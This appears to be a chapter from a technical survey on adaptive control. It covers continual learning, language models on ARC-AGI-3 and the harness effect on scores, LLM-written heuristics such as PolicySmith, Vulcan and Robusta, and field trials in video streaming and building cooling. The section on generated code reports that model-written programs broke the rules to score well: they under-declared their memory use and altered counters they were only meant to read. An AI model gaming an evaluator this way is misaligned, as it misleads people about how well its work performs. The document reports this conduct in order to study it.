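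Testing is harder too, because a test applies only to the version that took it. How much an adjustment weakens earlier tests depends on what it can alter:

- In RMA, no parameters change, so developers can test the whole system in advance, including the way it adapts.
- In Neural-Fly, only 12 coefficients change, and a theorem covers their effect as long as its assumptions hold.
- Jayasinghe and colleagues' correction has a fixed maximum size and fades when the robot is healthy, but they have no proof of stability.
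- In a network that goes on training, any behaviour can change, including behaviour that passed every test.

O'Connell and colleagues argue against adapting a whole network in flight because the updates are too slow for the control loop on current onboard computers and could produce unpredictable commands that make the drone unstable.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training a copy while the old version stays in service, then replacing the old version only if the copy passes the same tests. The tests can catch forgetting only if they include conditions that haven't occurred recently. With this approach, the system runs as a series of frozen policies, so it adapts somewhat more slowly but more safely. A field trial in a later section compares daily retraining with a fixed model.

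Training each new version from scratch on old and new data together avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity. According to Dohare and colleagues, this is the most common practice when there is a lot of new data, even though a single run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

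## Language models in unfamiliar environments and as writers of heuristics

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so a model that could cope with change without updating its parameters would be valuable. Some developers say that a general model can work out an unfamiliar environment this way. Others propose having the model program a new heuristic whenever an expert's old one no longer suits the conditions.

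### Adapting through the context

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word of a text. In use, it generates each new word from its context, which is all the text it has received and produced so far. Its behaviour can therefore change with the context even though its parameters don't.

Even a very simple fixed rule can adapt in this way if it uses a record of past events. One such rule is "expect an action to do what it did last time". If key 1 moved a block left in one game and turned it red in another, the rule predicts another move left in the first game and red in the second. Training gives a language model far better rules, but the principle is the same. It also applies to RMA, the walking robot's controller, which used a record of its recent motion.

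Adaptation of this kind is temporary. The context has a maximum length, and text that drops out of it no longer affects the model. When a new session starts with an empty context, the adaptation is lost.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this ability is a collection of small video games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the foundation's staff designed the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, it presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, and the grid doesn't change until it acts.

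In the prompt, the designers tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy. Later levels require the player to combine what it has learned, and they can also add new mechanics (*Memento 3*, 2026), so the player may have to revise its idea of the rules.

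ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so a typical person may well fail some games.

The score rewards players for using few actions. If a model finishes a level in a actions and h is roughly the median for the people who finished it, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions for each, a model that finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 20 actions and then gets stuck has level scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%.

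ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. In March 2026 the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a model could score about that much by finishing only the first level of four games at human speed. Newer models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

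Systems with less computing power score much lower. Entries in ARC Prize's public competition must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games.

Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests on them, Gemini 3's reasoning matched numbers to the right colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The designers made the unpublished games different from the 25 public ones to make such practice less useful, but this doesn't rule it out.

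### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, carries forward only the notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

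Suppose a model finds that a door opens when two blocks have the same colour, and suspects that a third block matters too. If it notes only the finding, it may have to use more actions to arrive at the suspicion again. Because of the squaring, a model that needs twice as many actions loses three quarters of the level's score.

OpenAI had seen a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the problem partly to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the history and long conversations summarised, so such a harness creates a distribution shift of its own by removing memory the model had in training.

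The run with the better result cost ARC Prize $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to repeat less work.

The Next Web's headline gives the harness too much credit over the model, since neither harness contains the rules of any game. The March tests passed each reply on to the next turn, much like the Standard harness, so better models probably explain most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. But changing the harness alone made a difference of 37 points, more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, and the 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get from the complete product.

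Other companies report similar jumps. NVIDIA says its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same final score for the same model. Both scores are self-reported and probably come from the public games, because ARC Prize restricts access to the others. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize has shown that a program can score 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

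Harnesses that people build for particular games can be as brittle as other expert designs. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on all 25. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. However, TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper names, so the gains seem to carry over unpredictably.

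Extra engineering can also fail to help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winning entry in its competition scored highest with all its extra components turned off. The entry's developer found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

### From unfamiliar games to drifting tasks

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described the games as logical rules in its own shorthand. *Memento 3* and *Schema* (2026) present agents that do this more formally, by writing programs that predict what a game will do.

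In *Memento 3*, each observation eliminates the candidate models that contradict it, and the rest keep their relative odds. Suppose key 1 might move a block one cell, two cells, or all the way to the wall, with odds of 4:2:1. If the block moves two cells and stops short of the wall, only the second model remains. One observation is enough to eliminate a model because the games are deterministic, whereas in a noisy task the observation might be a fluke.

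This method would have trouble if the rules changed without warning. After 100 presses that moved the block one cell, only the first idea would be left. If the key then began to move the block two cells, every idea would contradict some part of the record, including the one that was now correct. The agent could tell that something had changed but would have to decide how much of the record to discard, just as a bandit learner has to choose the length of its window.

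Players of ARC-AGI-3 rarely have to detect a change without warning, because new mechanics come with new levels. Completing a level also confirms that the player has understood the mechanics well enough. A heating controller, by contrast, isn't told when the tenants change or whether it has found the right setting. The games also pause while the model thinks, and thinking doesn't count as an action, whereas a drone in strong wind needs immediate corrections.

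The scores are therefore good evidence that a frozen model can figure out a new environment that does not change, but much weaker evidence that it can adapt to one that does. A version in which two keys swapped functions without warning halfway through a level would be more informative about adaptation.

GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost roughly $350 and $470 per game. That could be reasonable for redesigning a controller once, but not for running it every minute. It is cheaper to have a language model write a small program that makes the routine decisions.

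### How PolicySmith writes a caching heuristic

A cache stores copies of data that users are likely to request again. When it is full, a heuristic chooses what to discard. Two classic heuristics are LRU, which discards the least recently used object, and LFU, which discards the least frequently used.

Neither LRU nor LFU suits every workload. Suppose a cache has room for three objects, and A and B have each had two requests. Then C, D and E get one request each, followed by A and B again. LRU discards A and B to make room for D and E, so it misses both of the last requests, while LFU keeps A and B. But if users stop requesting A and B and alternate between C and D, LRU soon stores both, while LFU may keep discarding one to make room for the other.

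Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, present PolicySmith, which searches for a heuristic to suit one workload:

1. A person writes a template for a function that gives each object a score. The cache will discard the object with the lowest score. The function can use an object's size, age and number of requests, summaries of the whole cache, and a list of recent evictions.
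2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the template with LRU and LFU as examples and writes 25 candidate functions.
3. A checker compiles the code and returns any errors to the model.
4. An evaluator replays a recorded series of requests, called a trace, and counts the misses for each candidate.
5. The two best candidates so far become the examples for the next round.

The search stops after 20 rounds and 500 candidates. The language model's parameters never change, and the code improves because the examples improve, so this too is adaptation through context. The search produces a frozen policy fitted to data by trial and error, but an engineer can read it.

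The researchers ran eight searches, each on the trace of a single virtual machine or server, at a total cost of about $7 in language model fees. Each resulting heuristic matched or beat all 14 established ones on its own trace. However, the search had used that same trace to choose the heuristic, so this result measures how well the heuristic fits the trace, not how it will perform later.

One of these heuristics gives an object 20 points for each request and subtracts a point for every 500 units of size. An object with five requests and a size of 10,000 gets 100 − 20 = 80 points from these two terms. If objects became ten times larger, the same calculation would give −100, because the size penalty would outweigh the points for requests. Other parts of the heuristic would adjust automatically because they compare an object with the rest of the cache.

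### Generated code that broke the rules

The search optimises whatever the evaluator measures, and some programs score well by breaking the rules of the system. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) let a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write whole caching programs without a restrictive template. Several of these programs, including the highest-scoring one, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more objects than would really fit, which inflated their scores. With a million objects, the undeclared memory could reach 24 megabytes.

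The researchers also had a coding agent write ten heuristics. Four altered counters they were only supposed to read. Another contained a memory error that could have crashed the program, but the tests never triggered it.

A very narrow template prevented these errors but left little room to find better heuristics. When the model could only choose among eight objects that LRU had already selected, the best heuristic reduced misses by at most 7.76% compared with a simple first-in, first-out rule, while LRU alone reduced them by 7.53%.

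The Vulcan system has the language model write only the code that makes the decision, which computes either a score for ranking options or a single number such as a processor speed. People write the code that collects data and carries out decisions, along with a library of tools for moving averages, percentiles and similar statistics. The model can choose from these tools but can't change them. It also has to write in Anvil, a small language without pointers, open-ended loops or ways to reserve memory. As long as the library is sound, every valid Anvil program is therefore certain to finish and can't corrupt memory, though its decisions may still be poor.

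Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan's caching heuristics on 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object size, against nine strong baselines, some of them learned. The heuristics beat every baseline in two cases and ranked in the top three in 13. That is well below PolicySmith's eight out of eight, but Vulcan's test was harder because each search used only the first million requests of a trace, while the final score covered the whole trace.

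Vulcan did better on a problem that experts had studied less. Cloud companies sell spare computers cheaply but can take them back at any time. A scheduler has to decide when to use them while still finishing a job by its deadline. The best existing heuristic treats cheap computers as always unreliable, and in 52% of 21,600 simulated cases it cost more than a simple greedy rule. Vulcan's heuristic tracks how often cheap computers have been available recently and switches to reliable ones sooner when cheap ones are scarce. Its average savings over the greedy rule were almost five times those of the existing heuristic. Without the library that supplies the availability history, its savings fell by more than half.

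### Searching for the worst case

Average performance on typical inputs can hide rare failures. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, tried to remove such failures from a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths, then finds the best routes for the large ones.

Suppose a link can carry 10 units. Ten demands of 1 unit each have this link on their shortest path but could take a detour, while one demand of 10 units has no other route. The heuristic fills the link with the small demands and leaves no room for the large one, so the network carries 10 units instead of 20.

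Robusta, a system by Karimi and colleagues, first uses a program to search for inputs on which the heuristic falls furthest short of the best possible routing. It groups these inputs by the kind of mistake the heuristic makes and identifies where the heuristic's choices differ from the best ones. A language model turns this analysis into suggestions, then writes a separate heuristic for each group. For inputs like the example above, it wrote one that routes large demands first. Operators can choose a heuristic by inspecting the traffic, or run several and keep the best result.

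On 1,500 difficult inputs that the search hadn't used, the worst shortfall of Robusta's heuristic was 0.5% of the original heuristic's. The figure was 14% for FunSearch, an earlier system that tests its programs on random inputs. Both systems produced heuristics that ran about as fast as the original.

These inputs were difficult for the original heuristic, but, as with KataGo's defences, a new search might find worse cases for its replacements. The program that finds worst cases needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, and the researchers had no automatic way to make one from generated code. The figure of 28 may therefore make the replacements look better than they are.

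### Less brittle, or cheaper to replace?

If generated heuristics were less brittle than expert ones, they should still perform well on workloads they weren't fitted to. In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested an expert's heuristic, a rule for sharing requests to a language model among four graphics processors that a senior researcher had spent two weeks designing. They changed the workload, the model, the hardware and the goal, which became to handle as many requests as possible while 90% of users waited no more than 1.5 seconds for the first word. The table compares this test with tests of generated heuristics in conditions they weren't fitted to.

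| Heuristic | Fitted to | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's request router | Four processors, some very long requests and answers | Eight faster processors, long prompts and short answers | Met the time limit only up to 1.5 requests a second |
| PolicySmith, four caching heuristics | One virtual machine each | All 105 machines in the collection | Beat every established heuristic on 14–48% of machines |
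| PolicySmith, four more | One server each | All 14 servers in the collection | Beat every established heuristic on 21–64% of servers |
| Vulcan, choice of data for fast memory | One program on imitation hardware | Three other programs on real hardware | Matched the expert baseline |
| Robusta, traffic routing | Network with 20 nodes | Network with 196 nodes | Worst shortfall of 27%, against 46% for the original |

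The generated heuristics still worked in unfamiliar environments, but most lost much of their advantage. GDSF, an expert heuristic from 1998, had the best average in both PolicySmith collections, so it would have been the better choice for someone who needed a single rule for an unknown machine. Vulcan's memory heuristic beat the expert baseline by 14% on the program it was fitted to but only matched it on the others. Robusta's heuristic removed nearly all of the worst shortfall on the small network but only about two fifths of it on the large one.

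The expert's router did much worse than this, but it faced a larger change. Glia, a system of language-model agents that run experiments and revise their designs, produced a new router that met the time limit at up to 7 requests a second. The comparison favours Glia because only Glia could design for the new conditions. Hamadanian and colleagues acknowledge that Glia's first router also works less well when memory is plentiful and requests are short.

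Expert heuristics are often specialised too. When Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 existing caching algorithms on 106 traces, none was the best on even half of them. Whether a heuristic copes with change seems to depend on whether it measures the conditions it relies on, as Vulcan's scheduler does. An expert could write such a rule as well.

The evidence that generated heuristics are cheaper to replace is much stronger. With a budget of $30, Glia took two hours to match what the expert achieved in two weeks on the original workload. Vulcan's 32 caching heuristics cost $272 in model fees and reused one 74-line template. Where a computer can score the results, tools like these could reduce the kind of upkeep that R1 needed.

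Replacing a heuristic still takes time. Engineers or software must notice the change, record enough of the new workload and run the search, which took Vulcan two to four hours per caching heuristic. Dwivedula and colleagues rely on other software to detect changes, and the old heuristic keeps running, at reduced performance, until the new one is ready. They note that demand on a web cache can shift with the time of day, so an evening pattern might end before the search finishes. For such cases, engineers could keep a library of generated heuristics and let a monitor switch between them.

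## Field trials in video streaming and building cooling

Researchers have tested generated heuristics, like most of the systems in earlier sections, mainly on recorded data, in simulators and in laboratories. In a field trial, they run controllers with real users and equipment, so the test includes conditions that nobody thought to model. Those conditions never repeat exactly, so if one controller runs on Monday and another on Tuesday, the difference in their results may come from the weather or the users. A fair comparison therefore depends heavily on how researchers assign controllers to days or people.

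### How a video player chooses picture quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, which drains as the viewer watches. If the buffer empties, the video stalls.

For example, a two-second chunk at 5.5 megabits per second contains 11 megabits. It arrives in 1.1 seconds over a connection of 10 megabits per second, so the buffer grows by 0.9 seconds. If the connection slows to 2 megabits per second, the same chunk takes 5.5 seconds, and a viewer with 4 seconds of video in the buffer has to wait 1.5 seconds. A blurry version at 0.2 megabits per second would have arrived in 0.2 seconds.

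An adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses which version of each video chunk to send. Despite the name, most of these algorithms use fixed rules and settings. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) compared five of them on Puffer, a free Stanford University website that streams live American television.

| Algorithm | Kind | How it picks a version |
|---|---|---|
| BBA, the "buffer rule" | Engineered | Allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller |
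| MPC-HM | Engineered | Predicts the connection's speed from the last five measurements, then plans several chunks ahead |
| RobustMPC-HM | Engineered | Plans in a similar way but allows for errors in the prediction |
| Pensieve | Learned | A neural network chooses directly, after RL training in a simulator |
| Fugu | Hybrid | A neural network predicts how long each version would take to arrive, and an MPC planner chooses |

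Fugu's planner gives each possible choice a score:

score = picture quality − change in quality since the last chunk − 100 × seconds stalled

Fugu's network learned from real downloads on Puffer, and it predicts a probability for each of a range of arrival times. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, and a sharper version of the next chunk would add 3 points to the score if it arrived in time. The network predicts a 95% chance that this version will arrive in 1 second and a 5% chance that it will take 5 seconds. The expected stall is 5% of 2 seconds, or 0.1 seconds, which would lower the score by 10 points, so the planner picks a smaller version. A single prediction of 1 second would have left out the risk of a stall. Yan and colleagues tried a version of Fugu that made single predictions, and that version spent about five times as much of its time stalled.

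### 637,189 streams

The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019. Puffer assigned each viewing session to an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. Random assignment spreads slow connections and popular programmes roughly evenly across the algorithms, so with enough data, any remaining difference comes from the algorithms. The analysis covers 637,189 streams, totalling 13.1 years of video.

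Picture quality in the table is a measure called SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original. Higher is better.

| Algorithm | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) | Time stalled | Average visit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.01 | 0.98 | 0.12% | 31.0 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.74 | 0.13% | 33.6 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 1.05 | 0.17% | 31.6 |
| Buffer rule | 16.56 | 1.11 | 0.19% | 32.1 |
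| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.79 | 0.22% | 30.8 |

Pensieve did not clearly beat the buffer rule. It stalled slightly less, but this could easily be chance, because the margin of error on each stall figure was between 13% and 21%. Its picture quality was also worse. Fugu beat the buffer rule on both measures. Only RobustMPC-HM stalled less than Fugu, and it had the worst picture quality.

These differences are small for a typical viewer. In an hour of viewing, video stalled for about 7 seconds with the buffer rule and about 5 with Fugu. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer on average, but the increase came entirely from visits of more than three hours, and the researchers can't fully explain it.

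Stalls are rare (only 4% of streams had any), which makes them hard to measure. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two algorithms that differ by 15%. Earlier researchers had claimed improvements of roughly that size after tests lasting hours or days.

The comparison with Pensieve was somewhat uneven. Pensieve tries to maximise bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, which is only a rough guide to how the picture looks. The other four algorithms received the SSIM of every version in advance. This difference can't fully explain Pensieve's weaker results, because the buffer rule also delivered a higher average bitrate. The researchers had asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six versions and used the best one. But they designed Fugu themselves, and all the video came from a single university server.

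The result also does not count against RL in general. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet* (2020), classes Fugu as model-based RL, which learns to predict the environment and then plans with the predictions. Fugu's network has an easier task than Pensieve's because the player can check each prediction within seconds, whereas Pensieve's network has to learn which decisions lead to good results over a long series of chunks.

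### Training on an imitation of the Internet

Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator, which sends real video over an artificial connection. The connection's speed followed recordings of American home broadband. On Puffer, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm, including the ordinary Fugu. The two versions differed in where their training data came from, so training in the emulator almost certainly caused the poor performance.

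The emulator would also have misled anyone who used it to choose an algorithm. Pensieve stalled least there, and almost every algorithm seemed to offer a reasonable trade-off between stalls and picture quality. On Puffer the order was different. A simulation can't reveal whether the details it leaves out matter, and here they did. (The racing drone and the construction loader moved from simulator to reality far more successfully, perhaps because a few measurable quantities describe a machine better than they describe the Internet.)

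The researchers trained a version of Pensieve on more realistic recordings of connection speeds, taken from Puffer itself, and tested it in January 2020. Over 244,028 streams, it did slightly better than the original Pensieve but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu.

One likely reason is that a recording only shows how fast the connection was for the chunks that a player requested. When Pensieve requests different chunks in training, the simulator still replays the recorded speeds. On a real connection, a small chunk often travels more slowly on average than a large one, because it finishes before the connection reaches full speed. Fugu's network accounts for chunk size and learns from complete downloads, so it can learn this effect.

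Training Pensieve on live viewers would remove the need for a simulator. But if it takes two years of video to detect a 15% difference, learning by trial and error would be extremely slow for all but the largest services.

### Retraining every day

Fugu learned continually. Every day, a program retrained its network on the previous 14 days of data, giving more weight to recent days. Each retraining took about six hours on a server with 48 processor cores.

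To test whether daily retraining helped, Yan and colleagues kept frozen copies of the model from February, March, April and May 2019. Between August 2019 and the start of January 2020, they randomly assigned viewers to one of these copies or to the version that was still learning. Across 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even over the February copy, which was up to 11 months old by the end.

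The trial contained about two years of video per version, so it could have missed a reduction in stalls of less than roughly 15%. The researchers suggest that Puffer's audience may not have changed much, or that the neural network had already learned what it needed from two weeks of data. They also warn that a new group of users on an unfamiliar network could still cause trouble before the next retraining.

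The frozen February copy was still running six years later. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) report in *Into the Wild* that it stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019. They attribute this to survivorship bias, in which viewers with bad connections leave. Suppose half of a site's viewers have good connections and their video stalls 0.1% of the time, while video for the other half stalls 0.5% of the time. The average is 0.3%. If four fifths of the second group leave, the average falls to about 0.17%, though the algorithm hasn't changed. Faster home connections may also have helped. Either way, conditions were becoming easier, so the copy's six years of use are weak evidence that it could handle a change for the worse.

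### Puffer's leaders on other servers

Hoffman and colleagues built ABR-Arena, a platform with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, to test algorithms in more varied conditions. To avoid survivorship bias, they paid people to watch instead of relying on viewers who chose to come back. Between February and June 2025, 11,156 people in 93 countries watched for an average of 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

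They tested the buffer rule, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and two newer RL algorithms, Maguro and Unagi, whose developers had trained them in simulation on recordings from Puffer. On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi stalled less than Fugu, and the buffer rule stalled the most. In ABR-Arena, Maguro stalled 276.8% more than Fugu, and Unagi 264.8% more. The buffer rule stalled about as much as Fugu there, but its picture quality was worse.

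The results also varied by location. Maguro and Unagi both spent more than 3% of the time stalled when the server was in São Paulo. Maguro did worse in Ohio than in Zurich, while Unagi did worse in Zurich. Fugu was more consistent, though it stalled 86.4% more in São Paulo than in Ohio.

These results are preliminary and come from a small sample of 510 hours of video, or about five days per algorithm, compared with more than two and a half years per algorithm on Puffer. The hours were also split very unevenly between servers, with 302 from Zurich, 95 from Ohio, 93 from São Paulo and only 20 from Mumbai, so differences between individual cities deserve little weight. A nearly fourfold difference in stalls across the whole experiment is much harder to dismiss.

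Location may not be the only cause. A visit to Puffer lasted about half an hour on average, so most viewing happened after the buffer had time to fill. In a visit of less than three minutes, the start matters much more. An algorithm that takes risks early would look worse in ABR-Arena even if the connections were identical. The researchers could check this by comparing only the first three minutes of streams on Puffer.

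Large companies can detect much smaller effects. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes a ten-day trial of a hybrid system called LingXi on 8% of a video service's traffic. An engineered rule picks the highest bitrate at which it expects the next segment of video to arrive within a set fraction of the time left in the buffer, and LingXi adjusts only that fraction. If the fraction is 0.5 and the buffer holds 8 seconds, the limit is 4 seconds.

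For the first five days, both groups of viewers used the service without LingXi so that the researchers could measure existing differences between the groups. For the next five days, LingXi ran for one group and raised its overall score for viewing quality by 0.078–0.276% a day. Puffer could not have detected such a small gain. Five days are too few to show how LingXi would perform after a lasting change in the network.

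### Cooling two sites on alternate days

A building can't run two cooling controllers at once, so researchers have to divide the time between them. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did this at two sites with the building-equipment company Trane. One was a university campus, and the other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

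At both sites, chillers in a central plant cool water, and pumps send it through the buildings. The existing controller used rules that engineers had written from physics and experience. These rules determined which machines to run and set targets such as the water temperature.

The rule base and a learned policy alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects might persist, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

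The learned policy used about 9% less energy than the rule base at the university and 13% less at the other site, and it kept within the managers' limits about as reliably. Engineers had tuned the rule base before the trial, so it was probably a stronger baseline than the controller in an average building. The trial didn't include an MPC controller, so it didn't show whether learning was necessary for the savings.

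The savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves less to optimise. Both trials took place between seasons, so the savings over a whole year could differ.

### The rules around the learned policy

The policy used several neural networks to predict energy use and other measurements, such as temperatures. Every five minutes it evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded any that seemed likely to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It ranked options lower when the networks' predictions differed. Occasionally it chose a less certain option to learn more.

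Luo and colleagues surrounded these networks with a lot of hand-engineering:

- The policy had to obey 59 limits on its actions and tried to respect another 24 on what the sensors measured.
- The building's own software checked each action and could change it before passing it on.
- A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. Each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, so this decision needed a longer view than the networks had.
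- Experts chose 50 of the 176 available measurements as inputs.
- Before putting a new model into service, the team tested whether it had learned a few dozen known facts about the plant. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low but less when demand is high.

The team had almost a year of records from the rule base, but the rule base always behaved the same way, so the records contained little information about the effects of other actions. Networks trained on them predicted energy use from the weather and demand, without using the policy's actions. Ordinary measures of accuracy didn't reveal this fault, because the predictions were good as long as the rule base controlled the cooling.

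The researchers fixed this by hand-selecting inputs and training only on data from days when the learned policy was in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rule base. The reactor in the section on theory had a similar problem, since a controller can't learn the effects of its actions if it never varies them.

The plant also changed during use. Dirt and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores their efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. The policy learned to compensate for some of these errors, and a program retrained the policy's networks every day.

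It is unclear how much the retraining helped. The savings grew during the trial, but the researchers list more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. Yan and colleagues ran a frozen copy of their policy alongside the learning one on Puffer, but the cooling researchers had no time to do the same. Their trial is therefore evidence for the complete system, including its engineers, but provides little evidence about the value of continual learning.

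### Data centres and an occupied house

Claims about data centres are often harder to check. Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. The paper also cites savings of 14–21% from a more recent trial, in a working data centre, of an RL policy trained on existing records.

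*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of RL, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. The survey treats Luo and colleagues' work as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes more generally that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

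Direct field comparisons between MPC and RL are rare. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used both to heat an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers adjusted a heat pump's thermostat and planned ahead with a simple heat-flow model much like the one in the first section. Engineers fitted the MPC model beforehand and left it fixed. The RL controller learned its model and its priorities from past data, then updated them every day.

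| | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February–March 2023 | January–February 2025 |
| Days in the analysis | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved against a constant setting | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–30.9% | 2.6–38.3% |
| Estimated work on the controller for a new house | 5 days | 2 days |

The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial doesn't show which controller saves more. The tests also took place in different winters, and the researchers could correct for the weather only approximately. RL achieved some of its savings by keeping the house cooler. On one cold day the house was generally one or two degrees below the temperature the occupants wanted, and they complained of discomfort three times during the month.

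RL would take less labour than MPC by these estimates, but installing the equipment would add four days for either controller, bringing the totals to nine days for MPC and six for RL. The estimates come from one team and cover only its own two designs.

The daily updates had mixed results. The RL controller kept the house quite cold on its first day, and the updates then made it give more weight to comfort. But they also changed its model of the house, which by the end implied that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the controller didn't vary the temperature enough to learn the physics. They also point out that it planned in terms of electrical power but could only set the thermostat, so the heat pump often didn't follow the plan. The controller still saved energy despite the error in its model.

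### Savings that move next door

Metering only part of a building can overstate the energy a controller saves, even if the meter is accurate. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyse an example in which a room exchanges 45 watts with the outdoors and 90 watts with the rest of the building for each degree of temperature difference. If a controller lowers the room's temperature by 1 °C, the room needs 135 watts less heating once the temperature has settled. But 90 watts now flow in from the rest of the building, where the heating has to replace them. The building as a whole therefore saves only 45 watts, a third of the saving measured in the room.

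In a simulation of five cold days, the controlled room appeared to save $1.83, or 18% of its heating cost. Heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole bill. For a room with no outside walls, extra heating in the rest of the building would cancel the entire saving.

Heat from neighbouring areas may affect much of the evidence on savings. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of these explicitly corrected for this heat when reporting savings. The problem favours neither engineered nor learned controllers, but it makes savings from different trials hard to compare. The trial in the Indiana house avoids it because the controllers heated the whole house.

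### Applying a result somewhere else

A field trial can establish whether a controller worked at one site under real conditions, including communication errors and similar practical faults that most simulators leave out. Mulayim and colleagues report that an earlier study in a commercial test building found that controllers often failed because of such faults, not because of their algorithms.

The trial can't establish how well the controller would work elsewhere, because the average result depends on the local mix of conditions. Suppose a cooling policy saves 15% of the energy in cool weather and 5% in hot weather. A site that uses 80% of its cooling energy in cool weather will save 13% overall, and a site that uses 20% in cool weather will save 7%, even though the policy performs the same at both sites in each kind of weather.

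If researchers publish their results separately for each kind of weather, as Luo and colleagues did, engineers elsewhere can make this correction themselves. They still have to adapt the system to their own building. At the second site, Luo and colleagues used the same basic algorithm and saved time with a checklist of data problems from the first site. However, they expect that the engineering work per building will have to fall substantially before the system can be widely used.

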